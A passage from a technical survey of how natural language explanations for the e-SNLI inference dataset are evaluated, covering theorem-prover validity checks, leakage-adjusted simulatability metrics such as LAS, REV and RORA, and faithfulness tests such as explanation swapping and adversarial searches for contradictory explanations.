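Another pair needs more than its explanation provides. A man and a woman sit on a park bench, the hypothesis is "People outside," and the explanation is "A man and woman are at the park." Most readers would accept this. A logic program can't get from being at the park to being outside, because two assumptions are missing:

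- ∀x (Man(x) → Person(x)): every man is a person.
- ∀x ∀z (At(x, z) ∧ Park(z) → Outside(x)): anyone at a park is outside.

The hypothesis follows once both assumptions are added. The first is true by definition. The second is usually true, though not for someone in a park's indoor café, and it is the one that answers the question a doubtful reader would ask.

### Whether the human explanations are valid

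Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, applied this test by hand to human-written explanations from e-SNLI and two sets of science questions. They used only entailment pairs from e-SNLI. Researchers in language processing and semantics translated each argument into logic and chose one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Share of e-SNLI explanations |
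|---|---|
| Valid, and every statement is needed | 31.37% |
| Valid, but some statement is not needed | 31.37% |
| Invalid, but a plausible extra assumption would repair it | 17.65% |
| Invalid because of a logical error, such as confusing "some" with "all" | 9.80% |
| No discernible argument | 9.80% |

The paper concludes that most human explanations are invalid. Across the three datasets, an average of 57.66% were invalid, but on e-SNLI 62.74% were valid. The paper describes samples of 100, yet every e-SNLI percentage is a multiple of 1/51, so these results seem to come from 51 explanations. The margin of error on the valid share would then be about 13 percentage points. The verdicts are also open to dispute, since two annotators who judged the same e-SNLI explanations agreed on 75% of them.

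Half of the valid explanations contain something the argument doesn't need, and often they just repeat the hypothesis. For a premise about four people bandaging a head wound and a hypothesis about people bandaging an injured head, the annotator wrote "People are bandaging an injured head wound." An explanation that restates the hypothesis always passes a test of validity, because any statement follows from itself. A prover used as a grader would therefore give full marks for such repetition, although Camburu and colleagues gave it no credit.

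### Adding a theorem prover

Translating explanations by hand takes trained people even longer than grading them, so later work automated it. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, built a system called Explanation-Refiner from a language model and Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs. It works in a loop:

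1. The language model translates the premise, hypothesis and explanation into logic.
2. Isabelle reports any errors in the syntax, and the model corrects them.
3. The model drafts a proof and Isabelle checks each step.
4. If a step fails, the model receives the failed step, rewrites the explanation and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) improved the translation and the feedback in a successor called Faithful-Refiner, described in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*. Faithful-Refiner first has the model identify who does what to whom in each sentence. Both studies started from human-written explanations for 100 e-SNLI pairs.

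| System | Language model | Valid at the start | Valid after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner | GPT-4 | 36% | 84% |
| Explanation-Refiner | GPT-4o-mini | 13% | 30% |
| Explanation-Refiner | DeepSeek-V3 | 25% | 69% |
| Faithful-Refiner | GPT-4o-mini | 32% | 77% |
| Faithful-Refiner | GPT-4o | 39% | 89% |
| Faithful-Refiner | DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 95% |

The large increases show that a prover's feedback is useful for repairing explanations. Only the third column contains grades for the annotators' own explanations, since the figures in the last column are for versions that a language model produced from them.

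Even the starting figures depend more on the translation than on the explanations. The human-written text is the same in every row from the 2025 study, but the share judged valid ranges from 13% to 41%. Valentino and colleagues, translating by hand, found 63% of e-SNLI's entailment explanations valid, so many of the automatic rejections must be failures to translate or to find a proof. In the 2024 study, Llama2-70b repaired only 7% of the e-SNLI explanations by itself, but 65% when GPT-4 did the translating. A researcher comparing two models' explanations with such a system would have to use the same translator for both, and the system would still reject many good explanations.

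### Proofs of the wrong thing

A prover can also accept a bad explanation, because it treats every assumption as true. From the false assumption "Every woman is a mother" and the premise "A woman is in the park," it can validly derive "A mother is in the park." Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. Faithful-Refiner checks for contradictions by replacing the hypothesis with "False" and running the prover. If the prover can derive "False," the assumptions contradict each other.

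Rewritten e-SNLI explanations seldom exploited these loopholes. When people checked the explanations rewritten by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the 2024 study, all agreed with common sense and none merely repeated the premise and hypothesis. On one of the sets of science questions, about 2% of explanations contained a falsehood, such as the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false of snakes. But e-SNLI's arguments are short and mostly need one fact that everybody knows.

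Mistakes in translation are harder to catch. In the park example, Faithful-Refiner turned the explanation into the claim that some man and some woman are at some park, without linking them to the couple on the bench. If the two missing assumptions were added, the hypothesis would follow from this claim alone, and the proof would not use the premise.

Confusing "all" with "some" can likewise leave a proof intact. When Quan and colleagues removed the step in which the model checks these words, hand-counted errors of this kind on e-SNLI rose by 4 points to 10% for GPT-4o and by 6 points to 16% for DeepSeek-V3. Although the translations had become worse, the share of explanations that the prover ended up accepting as "valid" barely changed, falling from 89% to 87% for GPT-4o and rising from 95% to 96% for DeepSeek-V3.

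They also measured how faithful the logic was to the original text by turning it back into English and comparing the resulting sentence's vector with the original's. The average similarity on e-SNLI rose from 0.67 with the older system to 0.79 with the newer one. Like the other similarity scores, this one can miss small words that change the meaning.

Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, measure how often formal translations accepted by the proof assistant Isabelle also keep the meaning of the source text. Their system combines Isabelle with language models that judge whether the meaning is kept. On e-SNLI, Isabelle accepted 99.7% of the final translations, but only 63.3% were both accepted and, according to a separate judge model, faithful to the source.

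That judge makes many mistakes itself. It agreed with human labels on e-SNLI 70.2% of the time, rejected 16.4% of the correct translations and passed 39.2% of the incorrect ones. If p is the true share of correct translations, then

0.836p + 0.392(1 − p) ≈ 0.633,

which gives p ≈ 0.54. In a small sample that the researchers labelled by hand, 52% of the final translations were correct. So for nearly half of the pairs, the prover had accepted something other than the argument in the text.

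The judges inside the system varied just as much in how often they agreed with human labels. The one that compared single statements with their source sentences agreed 83.0% of the time. Another, which checked whether the translation included every claim in the source, agreed 51.8% of the time. It rejected nearly half of the correct cases and accepted all the incorrect ones. False rejections do damage because they send correct translations back for revision. By hand count, revision repaired 16% of the e-SNLI problems and spoiled 8%.

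In one spoiled case, the system completed the proof by adding the assumption that someone is human, and no judge objected. The assumption is harmless in itself, but the annotator never wrote it. A grader that fills such gaps without reporting them no longer measures whether the explanation was complete.

### Whether an explanation has to be a proof

Whether filling such gaps is a mistake depends on what an explanation should contain. Valentino and colleagues attribute many missing assumptions to people's habit of taking common knowledge for granted. The e-SNLI annotators were instructed to focus on the less obvious elements, which encouraged this habit. Stating first that men are people would make an explanation of the park pair more complete but less helpful.

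The share of acceptable explanations in the 2021 sample rises from 63% to 80% if one includes those that a plausible assumption would repair. Camburu and colleagues also gave e-SNLI's entailment explanations about 80% of the available credit. The match is partly a coincidence, because they gave no credit for repetition and some credit for incomplete arguments, but it suggests that ordinary graders fill in obvious gaps without thinking.

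Some gaps should count against an explanation. For the three men in hoods, "three young men are people" skips the only step anyone would dispute, from facing a camera to posing. A prover treats both this gap and the one about men being people as missing assumptions. The difference is whether a reader would accept them, which depends on the world and the audience and can't be determined by logic.

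A prover would therefore be more useful if it listed the assumptions it had to add rather than giving a verdict of valid or invalid. People, or a tested judge, could then decide whether each assumption is obvious, doubtful or false. This would be easier than finding the assumptions themselves, since it takes some care to notice that an explanation relies on an unstated premise such as "anyone at a park is outside", but only seconds to accept the premise once it is written down.

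Abzianidze proposes using proofs instead of free text as the explanations for evaluation. The proofs use the tableau method, which tries to construct a situation where the premise is true and the hypothesis false. For the violin pair, a woman would have to be playing a violin while no woman is playing an instrument, which is a contradiction because a violin is an instrument. If every such attempt fails, the premise entails the hypothesis. A program can then compare the steps of the proof with those of a reference proof.

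Abzianidze's prover, LangPro, could supply the reference proofs. On SICK, a dataset of simple sentence pairs, 94% of its entailment and contradiction predictions matched the dataset's labels. Abzianidze expects at least 20,000 proofs from existing datasets with more than a million pairs in total. That would be ten times as many as in the largest comparable collection of hand-made proofs, but it would cover only about 2% of the pairs, presumably the easier ones.

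Neutral pairs, a third of e-SNLI, remain a problem for any method based on proofs. The 2021 study and both refiners tested only whether a hypothesis follows. One can also test for a contradiction by trying to prove that the hypothesis is false. Showing that the swing pair is neutral would require two possible situations that fit the caption, one in which the woman is the child's mother and one in which she is an aunt. A prover's failure to find a proof doesn't show that a pair is neutral, since the prover would also fail on the violin pair if it lacked the fact that a violin is an instrument.

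## Label leakage and simulatability: whether an explanation adds information

An e-SNLI explanation usually reveals its label, which researchers call label leakage. Camburu and colleagues' classifier predicted 96.83% of the labels correctly from the human-written explanations alone, and Wiegreffe and colleagues' classifier predicted 97.67%. Leakage makes it hard to measure how useful an explanation is, because a reader can infer the label from it without learning why the label is correct.

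### Why leakage is not a fault in itself

Most of the leakage probably comes from e-SNLI's set sentence patterns, each of which points to one label whatever words fill its slots.

The same fact can leak the label in one wording and not in another. Camburu and colleagues' example "A woman is a person" doesn't reveal the label, because it can support either entailment or contradiction. An annotator explaining why "There is no person in the park" is a contradiction could instead write that there "cannot be no person in the park" if a woman is there, which makes the same argument but reveals the label.

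Hase and colleagues do not consider leakage a fault in itself. A good argument normally makes its conclusion clear. The swing explanation, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother", leaks its label and also gives the reason for it. In another neutral pair, a clergyman puts a black substance on a man's forehead, and the hypothesis is that the men are at church. The annotator's explanation, "You can not infer they are at church", also leaks the label, so label recovery can't distinguish it from the swing explanation. But it gives no reason for the label, such as that a clergyman could do the same in a hospital.

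### From simulatability to LAS

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output. The observer can be a person or another model. Let C(x, e) be 1 if the observer predicts the model's label correctly from the sentence pair x and the explanation e, and 0 otherwise. Let C(x) and C(e) be the same for an observer who has only the pair or only the explanation. The gain from one explanation is then

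C(x, e) − C(x),

which is 1 if the explanation corrects the observer's guess, −1 if it misleads the observer, and 0 if it makes no difference. The observer has to predict the label that the model chose, even if that label is wrong. An argument for a wrong label, like e-InferSent's about the hooded men, can therefore earn credit.

Hase and colleagues trained T5-Base as the observer on the outputs of the model under study. During training, they removed the whole pair from some inputs and the whole explanation from others, so that one network learned to predict from the pair, the explanation, or both. Without this step, the observer relied too heavily on explanations and did poorly when it had only the pair, which would have made the explanations look more useful than they were.

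An average of these gains still rewards an explanation that just states the label. Hase and colleagues therefore divide the explanations into a leaking group, where C(e) = 1, and a non-leaking group, where C(e) = 0. They calculate the average gain in each group and give the two averages equal weight. With n₁ leaking and n₀ non-leaking items, the leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) is

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ_leaking [C(x, e) − C(x)]

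LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ_non-leaking [C(x, e) − C(x)]

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁)/2

Here is an invented example with 100 items:

| Group | Items | Right without the explanation | Right with it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 81 | 89 | +8.9 |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 8 | 5 | −30.0 |
| All | 100 | 89 | 94 | +5.0 |

The explanations raise the observer's accuracy by 5 points, but LAS is (8.9 − 30.0)/2, or about −10.6. The two figures differ only because LAS weights the groups equally; weighting them by size would give +5 again. Each non-leaking item therefore counts nine times as much as a leaking one. If the observer got one more non-leaking item right with the explanation, LAS would rise by 5 points and the unadjusted gain by 1.

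The imbalance is greater on e-SNLI. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the human explanations leak, which leaves roughly 300 non-leaking ones among the 9,824 test pairs. Each of these counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one.

The equal weights limit the influence of leakage but don't remove it. "You can not infer they are at church" belongs to the leaking group and has an item score of 1, because the observer predicted the wrong label from the pair alone and the right one with the explanation. Within its group, it counts as much as an explanation that gives a reason.

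The non-leaking group also mixes explanations that leave the label open, like "A woman is a person", with explanations that point to a different label from the one the model chose. The second kind will mislead the observer, so a low LAS₀ can mean that a model's explanations contradict its predictions, not that they lack information.

### Scores on SNLI

Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those from four T5 designs. In multi-task (MT) designs, one model produces both the label and the explanation. In serial-task (ST) designs, a second model chooses the label using generated explanations. Rationalizing (RA) designs give the generator a label to explain, while reasoning (RE) designs have it write the explanation without one. ST-RA, like NILE, generates an explanation for every possible label. The margins in the table are 95% intervals.

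| Explanations | LAS | Observer's accuracy with pair and explanation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 98.36% | – |
| MT-RE | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 93.72% | 19.54 |
| MT-RA | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 99.97% | 19.41 |
| ST-RE | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 93.87% | 19.96 |
| ST-RA | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 99.84% | 20.94 |

MT-RE and MT-RA are 20 points apart on LAS but almost equal on BLEU. This is further evidence that similarity to the reference explanations doesn't measure whether an explanation helps anyone predict the model's output.

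The designs that explain a given label scored better than their counterparts. MT-RE scored low because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the observer. It generates its explanation without access to the label it outputs, so the two can disagree. ST-RE's explanations mostly leaked on pairs where the observer could already predict the label, so they could add little.

Hase and colleagues conclude that ST-RA roughly matches human explanations on this score, but stress that this does not make the explanations equal in other respects. The intervals are too wide to support a stronger conclusion, running from about 2 to 11 for ST-RA and from just above 0 to 8.5 for MT-RA. Half of the score comes from the small number of non-leaking explanations.

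The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. With two other random seeds, MT-RE scored −5.55 and −4.66 instead of −15.83. It was still the lowest of the five both times, but by a much smaller margin. The human explanations scored 1.68 and 5.34 in those two runs, although their text was the same in all three.

Replacing the T5-Base observer with RoBERTa-Large had a larger effect. The human explanations then scored −1.09 ± 2.69, so by this measure they no longer helped. ST-RA still had the highest average, but its interval extended nearly 10 points either way. LAS measures what one observer gains from a set of explanations, so scores from papers that use different observers are not comparable.

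The researchers also tried to train models for a high score. They rewarded an explanation when the observer could predict the label from the pair and explanation together, and penalised it when the explanation alone was enough. This raised MT-RE's score on SNLI from −15.83 to −10.08, the only statistically significant change among the four they tested with their more stable training method. But ordinary retraining with a different seed had raised the score by more, so the improvement could be due to chance. Training for the score also lowered BLEU by about three points.

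### Whether the observer behaves like a person

Three of the researchers checked their automatic observer by playing its role for 600 items from SNLI and a set of commonsense questions. For each item, one person saw only the input, another saw only the explanation, and the third saw both. The explanations came from both humans and ST-RA.

Results for people and the T5 observer matched fairly well on which explanations leak (rank correlation 0.53), but less well on which ones help (0.29 for the item scores of −1, 0 and 1). Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, only 50 helped a person, while 104 made no difference to the person, often because the input was already enough. Of the 85 explanations that misled T5, only 23 misled a person. One that misled only T5 was "Some TV is not enough to be on a neverending break", written for a premise about taking a break to watch some TV.

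The T5 observer also missed many leaks. People could identify the label from 87 of the 214 explanations that it classed as non-leaking. This matters because the non-leaking group determines half of the score. The researchers balanced their sample between the leaking and non-leaking groups, so the share could differ in the full test set.

Crowdworkers then rated explanations from 1 to 5 by how well each one showed why someone had picked the answer. On SNLI, leaking explanations averaged 3.21 and non-leaking ones 3.02. Explanations that helped the observer did not get higher ratings than those that made no difference. Among the leaking ones, these two groups averaged 3.18 and 3.25 respectively.

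In a regression that included the observer's three predictions, whether an explanation leaked the label was the strongest predictor of its rating. Leaking added 0.27 points, while a correct prediction from the pair and explanation together added 0.20. The order reverses without the regression, where the difference in average ratings was 0.19 points for leakage and 0.37 for the combined prediction. Still, a rater asked whether an explanation supports a label will probably favour one that makes the label obvious, so scores based on that question, such as WT5's 90%, may partly measure leakage.

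### Predicting the correct label instead

Wiegreffe and colleagues use a variant in which the observer predicts the dataset's label rather than the model's. They made this change because some of their experiments add so much noise to the input that the model's outputs become impossible to predict. The variant, which later papers call RQ (rationale quality), does not adjust for leakage.

Human e-SNLI explanations scored 7.77, meaning they raised the observer's accuracy by 7.77 percentage points. The observer reached 98.72% accuracy with them, so it must have reached 90.95% from the pairs alone. The highest possible score was therefore 9.05, and the human explanations achieved most of it. Explanations from a model that writes the label first scored −0.86, and those from a model without labels scored −1.63.

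These explanations may be useful despite their negative scores. When a model chooses a wrong label and explains it well, the observer will tend to follow the explanation and get the dataset's label wrong. RQ therefore depends heavily on the model's label accuracy, which researchers already measure directly.

### REV: information beyond a restatement

LAS and RQ only record whether the observer's prediction is right, so an excellent explanation gets no credit if the observer can already predict the label. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses probabilities instead, and compares each explanation with a vacuous one that combines the input and the label in a sentence. For the premise "A dog running in the surf" and the hypothesis "A dog is at the beach", the vacuous explanation is "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach."

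They train two evaluators to predict the label y. One, g′, receives only the vacuous explanation b, and the other, g, also receives the real explanation r. The score is

REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y).

For example, if the real explanation raises the label's probability from 0.6 to 0.9, REV is ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. An explanation that adds nothing scores 0, and one that points to another label scores below 0.

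The e-SNLI scores were very low:

| Explanations | e-SNLI | ECQA (commonsense questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.0752 | 0.7943 |
| Model given the correct label | 0.0079 | 0.7806 |
| Model that writes the label first | 0.0055 | 0.5840 |
| Model that writes the explanation first | 0.0047 | 0.5599 |

A score of 0.0752 on e-SNLI means that human explanations raised the label's probability by about 8% on average, whereas those in ECQA more than doubled it. Chen and colleagues think the increase on e-SNLI is small because most of its explanations follow a label-specific template like "A implies B" and provide no reasoning.

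An explanation can follow a template and still be informative. When graded by hand, the human explanations in e-SNLI earned about 90% of the available credit, which would be impossible if most of them gave no reason.

The vacuous explanation may be a larger part of the problem. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RORA* that REV stops working when the vacuous explanation reveals the label. For e-SNLI, Chen and colleagues built the vacuous explanation by joining the premise and hypothesis with "implies", "contradicts" or "is not related to", then had a model paraphrase the result. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning still states the label. If g′ gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 from that paraphrase, even a perfect explanation can score no more than −ln 0.95, or about 0.05.

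This ceiling could explain why e-SNLI's human explanations score so far below ECQA's, but not why the model's explanations score a tenth as high as the human ones. When the model is given the correct label, the vacuous explanation is the same for both, so the difference must come from g. The model's explanations may be less informative, or g may work better on human wording because Chen and colleagues trained it on human explanations.

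Crowdworkers rated how much the explanations for 230 ECQA examples added beyond the question and answer, and REV ranked the four sources of explanations in the same order as the crowdworkers did. LAS and RQ did not, and both gave high scores to vacuous explanations. However, REV does not measure whether an explanation is true, so "Every woman is a mother" could score well if it raised the probability of the label.

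### RORA: removing the words that leak

Jiang and colleagues try to measure only the part of an explanation that doesn't leak. Their method, RORA, has three steps:

1. Train a small, simple model to predict the label from the explanation alone, and find the words that influence it most. A weak model can hardly follow an argument, so it has to rely on words that give the label away.
2. Have a T5 model rewrite those words to suit each possible label, leaving the rest of the explanation as it was.
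3. Train an evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from using whatever differs between them.

The score is the average of log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x), where the first probability comes from this evaluator and the second from a model that receives only the input. Deleting the leaking words isn't enough, because the remaining text can reveal what they were. In English, for instance, the form of the surrounding verb may show that the missing word was "not".

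Jiang and colleagues tested the scores on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. Its human explanations are lists of relevant facts. A good score should stay about the same when someone adds the answer to those facts and be low for an explanation that only states the answer.

| Explanation | RORA | REV | LAS | RQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
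| Relevant facts and the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 |
| Question and answer reworded as a statement | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 |

Only RORA gives the scores it should. LAS is undefined in two rows because every explanation leaks, so the non-leaking group is empty and the calculation divides by zero. REV gives its highest score to the bare answer. In a separate test, an explanation that only repeated the question scored 0.436 on REV, because the evaluators are otherwise given only the vacuous explanation, not the question.

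RORA's scores for individual explanations also correlated better with human judgments, at 0.36 against REV's 0.05. That is still modest, and like REV, RORA doesn't measure whether an explanation is true. The penalty in the third step also needs tuning, because if it is too strong, the evaluator ignores nearly everything and all scores approach zero.

Jiang and colleagues tested RORA on yes/no and commonsense questions but not on natural language inference, where it might give a low score to a good explanation. In the swing explanation, the words "does not imply" leak the label but also state the reason. If the evaluator learns to ignore them, it is left with "child", "daughter", "woman" and "mother", which amount to highlighted words from the sentence pair. On StrategyQA, by contrast, the facts still support the answer after the leaking words are gone.

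### FRAME: testing the scores themselves

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, tested simulatability scores in three ways. They replaced the explanation with the model's predicted label, such as the word "neutral". They argue that this should get the highest score, because nothing could agree better with the label than the label itself. The score should also change if the word is replaced with one that has a different meaning, and it should be about equal for items that the model labelled correctly and incorrectly.

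They compared several versions of the observer on e-SNLI. The pretrained observer in the first row is close to the one Hase and colleagues used, but doesn't adjust for leakage. The second predicts the dataset's label, as in RQ. Like the first, the third predicts the model's label, but it starts from random parameters, so it has learned no English before training on the task.

| Observer | Score when the explanation is the label | Change when the label's meaning changes | Gap between correctly and wrongly labelled items |
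|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, predicts the model's label | 9.10 | 5.23 | 32.97 |
| Pretrained, predicts the dataset's label | −1.70 | 40.53 | 20.18 |
| Not pretrained, predicts the model's label | 54.77 | 40.83 | 1.85 |

The first observer's score of 9.10 is low because a pretrained model can predict most SNLI labels from the pair alone. If this observer is always right when given the label, it must be right about 91% of the time without the label. The large gap in the last column probably has the same cause. When the model labels a pair correctly, the observer has usually predicted that label already, so it can improve mainly on the pairs the model labels incorrectly.

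Leaving out pretraining solves this problem, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an observer without it may reason less like the model it is meant to predict. Such an observer would also be a poor substitute for a human reader, because a network that learns English only from the task could easily learn little more than that "does not imply" signals the neutral label.

The first test also conflicts with the purpose of LAS and REV, because it requires the highest score for a bare statement of the label, which contains no reason. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the label gives very little information about how a model or a person reasoned, and conclude that researchers should move beyond scores of this kind.

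### Large language models as observers

Better models have worsened the problem of observers that already know the answer. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested four open language models as observers on text classification tasks, using texts such as film reviews and short biographies. The observers received examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its output on new texts. The new texts came without explanations, so an explanation could not give away the answer.

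The classifier had mislabelled half of the test items, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, an observer that had seen only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7, so it matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without seeing any of its predictions. Adding explanations, including free-text ones, changed the observers' predictions only slightly. With one of the four observers, Llama-3.1-8B, even the small benefit disappeared. Poché and colleagues suspect that the observers mostly solve the task themselves, though they do not rule out that the explanations contained little useful information.

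Hiding the class names behind labels like "Class_1" prevents this but reintroduces leakage. The researchers added a dummy explanation that only names the class, and it beat every real explanation of the type they compared it with. They recommend including such a dummy in any comparison with hidden class names, and testing on more of the model's errors.

The second recommendation would help on e-SNLI too. If a model labels 90% of the pairs correctly, an observer that always gives the correct label predicts 90% of the model's outputs, so explanations can raise the observer's accuracy by at most 10 points. On a test set where the model mislabels half of the items, they could raise it by up to 50 points.

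Other researchers avoid leakage by changing what the observer receives or predicts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* measures simulatability only for explanations made of words from the input, since free text could leak the predicted label. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) keep free-text explanations but have the observer predict the model's answer to a changed version of the question, so stating the original answer doesn't by itself reveal the new one.

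## Whether the explanation reflects how the label was reached

Suppose two systems give the same label and the same explanation for every SNLI pair, but one compares the two sentences and the other relies on cues in the hypothesis. They would have the same label accuracy, BLEU score and correct-at-100. They could also have the same perplexity, which depends only on how well a system predicts explanations that annotators wrote without seeing the system. So none of the four scores can measure whether an explanation is faithful to how the system reached its label.

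To tell such systems apart, researchers change the input or the explanation and observe how the output responds.

### Swapping explanations in NILE

NILE's explanation processor chooses the label from the sentence pair and one candidate explanation per label. If it relies on the explanations' arguments, it should do badly when those arguments come from other pairs. Kumar and Talukdar tested this on the validation set by replacing each explanation with a random one for the same label. The neutral explanation of the swing pair might become "Not every patient is a man." They also tried removing the explanations or the sentence pair.

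| Processor | Negative examples in training? | Normal input | Swapped explanations | Pair only | Explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | 91.6% | 88.1% | 33.8% | 69.4% |
| Aggregate | No | 91.6% | 89.6% | 33.8% | 74.5% |
| Append | No | 91.7% | 88.5% | 91.2% | 72.9% |
| Independent | Yes | 91.3% | 35.3% | 33.8% | 46.1% |
| Aggregate | Yes | 91.2% | 31.6% | 33.8% | 40.7% |

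Processors trained without negative examples did almost as well when given explanations from unrelated pairs. They had presumably learned to recognise an explanation's label from its wording, the shortcut that the negative examples were meant to prevent. When processors were trained with negative examples, their accuracy on unrelated explanations fell to about chance.

The last two columns are based on a common test of highlighted words, which checks whether a model does badly without them and well with nothing else. Kumar and Talukdar argue that this test misleadingly makes the processors trained without negative examples look more faithful, since they score higher on explanations alone. The swapping test results support this argument. The drop to 33.8% without explanations is not evidence of faithfulness either, because the design of Independent and Aggregate makes it unavoidable.

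If a model fails the swapping test, its label hardly depends on the explanation's argument. Passing shows that the label depends on the explanation's content, but it might not depend on the argument. For example, the processor could reject "Not every patient is a man" just because the swing pair mentions no patient. A harder test would swap in a false explanation about the same scene, such as "Not every mother is a woman." NILE was also trained on negative examples that closely resemble the swapping test.

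The swapping test works only if the label depends on the explanation. e-InferSent and WT5 produce the label before the explanation, so swapping the explanation would not change the label. Researchers have to change the input to test those systems.

### Searching for contradictory explanations

A model that explains one label with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside" has a problem somewhere. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, looked for such pairs in the 2018 explain-then-predict model with attention. They kept the premise fixed and searched for a new hypothesis that would make the model contradict itself:

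1. Train a reverse model that takes a premise and an explanation and writes the hypothesis. On test pairs, it reproduced the original hypothesis word for word 32.78% of the time.
2. Take an explanation from the original model and write statements that contradict it. A program does this by deleting "not", or by moving the key phrases into another label's sentence pattern. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously", for example, becomes "Eat implies sleep."
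3. Give each statement to the reverse model to get a hypothesis that might provoke it.
4. Give that hypothesis to the original model, and count a contradiction if its explanation exactly matches one of the statements.

Starting from the 9,824 test pairs, the search found 1,044 contradictions, 540 of them distinct. Some of the new hypotheses were unnatural, such as "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." In a random sample of 100, 82% were realistic, which implies about 443 distinct contradictions with realistic inputs, equal to 4.51% of the number of test pairs.

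The 4.51% rate depends on how hard one searches. The exact-match rule misses contradictions that are worded differently, such as "Snowboarding is an indoor sport." But Camburu and colleagues tried three times to find contradictions by hand and found none, so an ordinary user would probably meet them much less often than this rate suggests.

A contradiction between a model's explanations shows that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the model's reasoning or in the explanations. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that answers two questions about the same picture, explaining one answer by saying that there is a dog and the other by saying that there isn't. If the model detected the dog when processing one question but missed it for the other, both explanations are faithful and the fault is in its reasoning. If it detected the dog both times, one explanation is unfaithful.

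The snowboarding case looks more like faulty reasoning. The model's label classifier receives only the explanation, so the false statement helped produce the wrong label, contradiction, for the hypothesis "The guy is outside." But the classifier may have used only the words "is not", in which case the claim about snowboarding did not affect the label.

In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) made the search for contradictions faster. They added "not" to explanations, replaced adjectives and adverbs with their opposites, and replaced the last noun with an unrelated one, using ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. On a version of WT5 with 220 million parameters, their search took 40 minutes and found contradictions for 12.88% of the e-SNLI test pairs. The older method took ten days and found them for 2.19%. In one case, WT5 explained that "A dirt bike is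 a motorbike" when the hypothesis was "A man is on a motorbike", but that a dirt bike is not a motorbike when the hypothesis was "The man is riding a motorbike."

For NILE, the faster search succeeded on 3.13% of the pairs. People also rated NILE's explanations slightly higher than WT5's, at 0.80 against 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. But on CoS-E's commonsense questions, WT5's explanations were rated higher than another model's (0.55 against 0.43) and had more contradictions (0.95% against 0.42%). Jang and colleagues conclude that better explanations don't necessarily mean fewer contradictions.

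Adding relevant ConceptNet facts to the input reduced the rate from 3.13% to 2.42% for NILE and from 12.88% to 11.45% for WT5, though the change for WT5 was not statistically significant. Even a model with no contradictions could be unfaithful. If its explanation generator has learned that dirt bikes are motorbikes, its explanations will be consistent about this regardless of how the model chooses its labels.

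### Whether the label and explanation depend on the same input

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested a self-rationalizing T5 model for two properties that they consider necessary for faithfulness, though not sufficient.

They call one of them robustness equivalence, which means that noise in the input should disturb the label and the explanation to a similar degree. If the label changed under noise while the explanation stayed good, or the reverse, the same process would be unlikely to have produced both. The researchers added random numbers to the vectors that represent the input words, then counted how many labels changed and measured how much the explanations still helped a second model predict the correct label.

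Labels and explanations broke down at about the same level of noise. One commonsense question was what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. With moderate noise, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation. With somewhat more noise, it repeated fragments of the question and gave the explanation "a hamburger is a hamburger". The researchers reached the same conclusion for e-SNLI.

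The other property is feature importance agreement, which means that the words that matter for the label should also matter for the explanation. The paper measures how much a word matters for the label by how strongly a tiny change in the word's vector would affect the label's score. It then masks the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words, retrains the model on the masked data, and checks whether its explanations are worse than after masking random words. The reverse test masks the words that matter for the explanation and checks the labels. T5 passed in both directions on e-SNLI and CoS-E.

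These tests are easy to pass. The noise that breaks the label and the explanation also makes the whole output incoherent. The label and explanation also come from the same encoded input, so they would tend to fail together even if they used different parts of it. The masking test requires only that the important words overlap more than random words would. A model that picks neutral because of the word "mother", and then writes about both "woman" and "mother", could pass. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) criticises the tests for loose thresholds and poorly justified design choices. A failure would have been more informative than the pass, because it would have shown that the explanation was at least partly independent of the label.

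### Inserting a word that changes the label

If adding one word changes the label, that word must have affected the decision, so one might expect the new explanation to mention it. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) tests this. In one pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model chose neutral because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to contradiction, which is reasonable because the suit is black. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention "blue".

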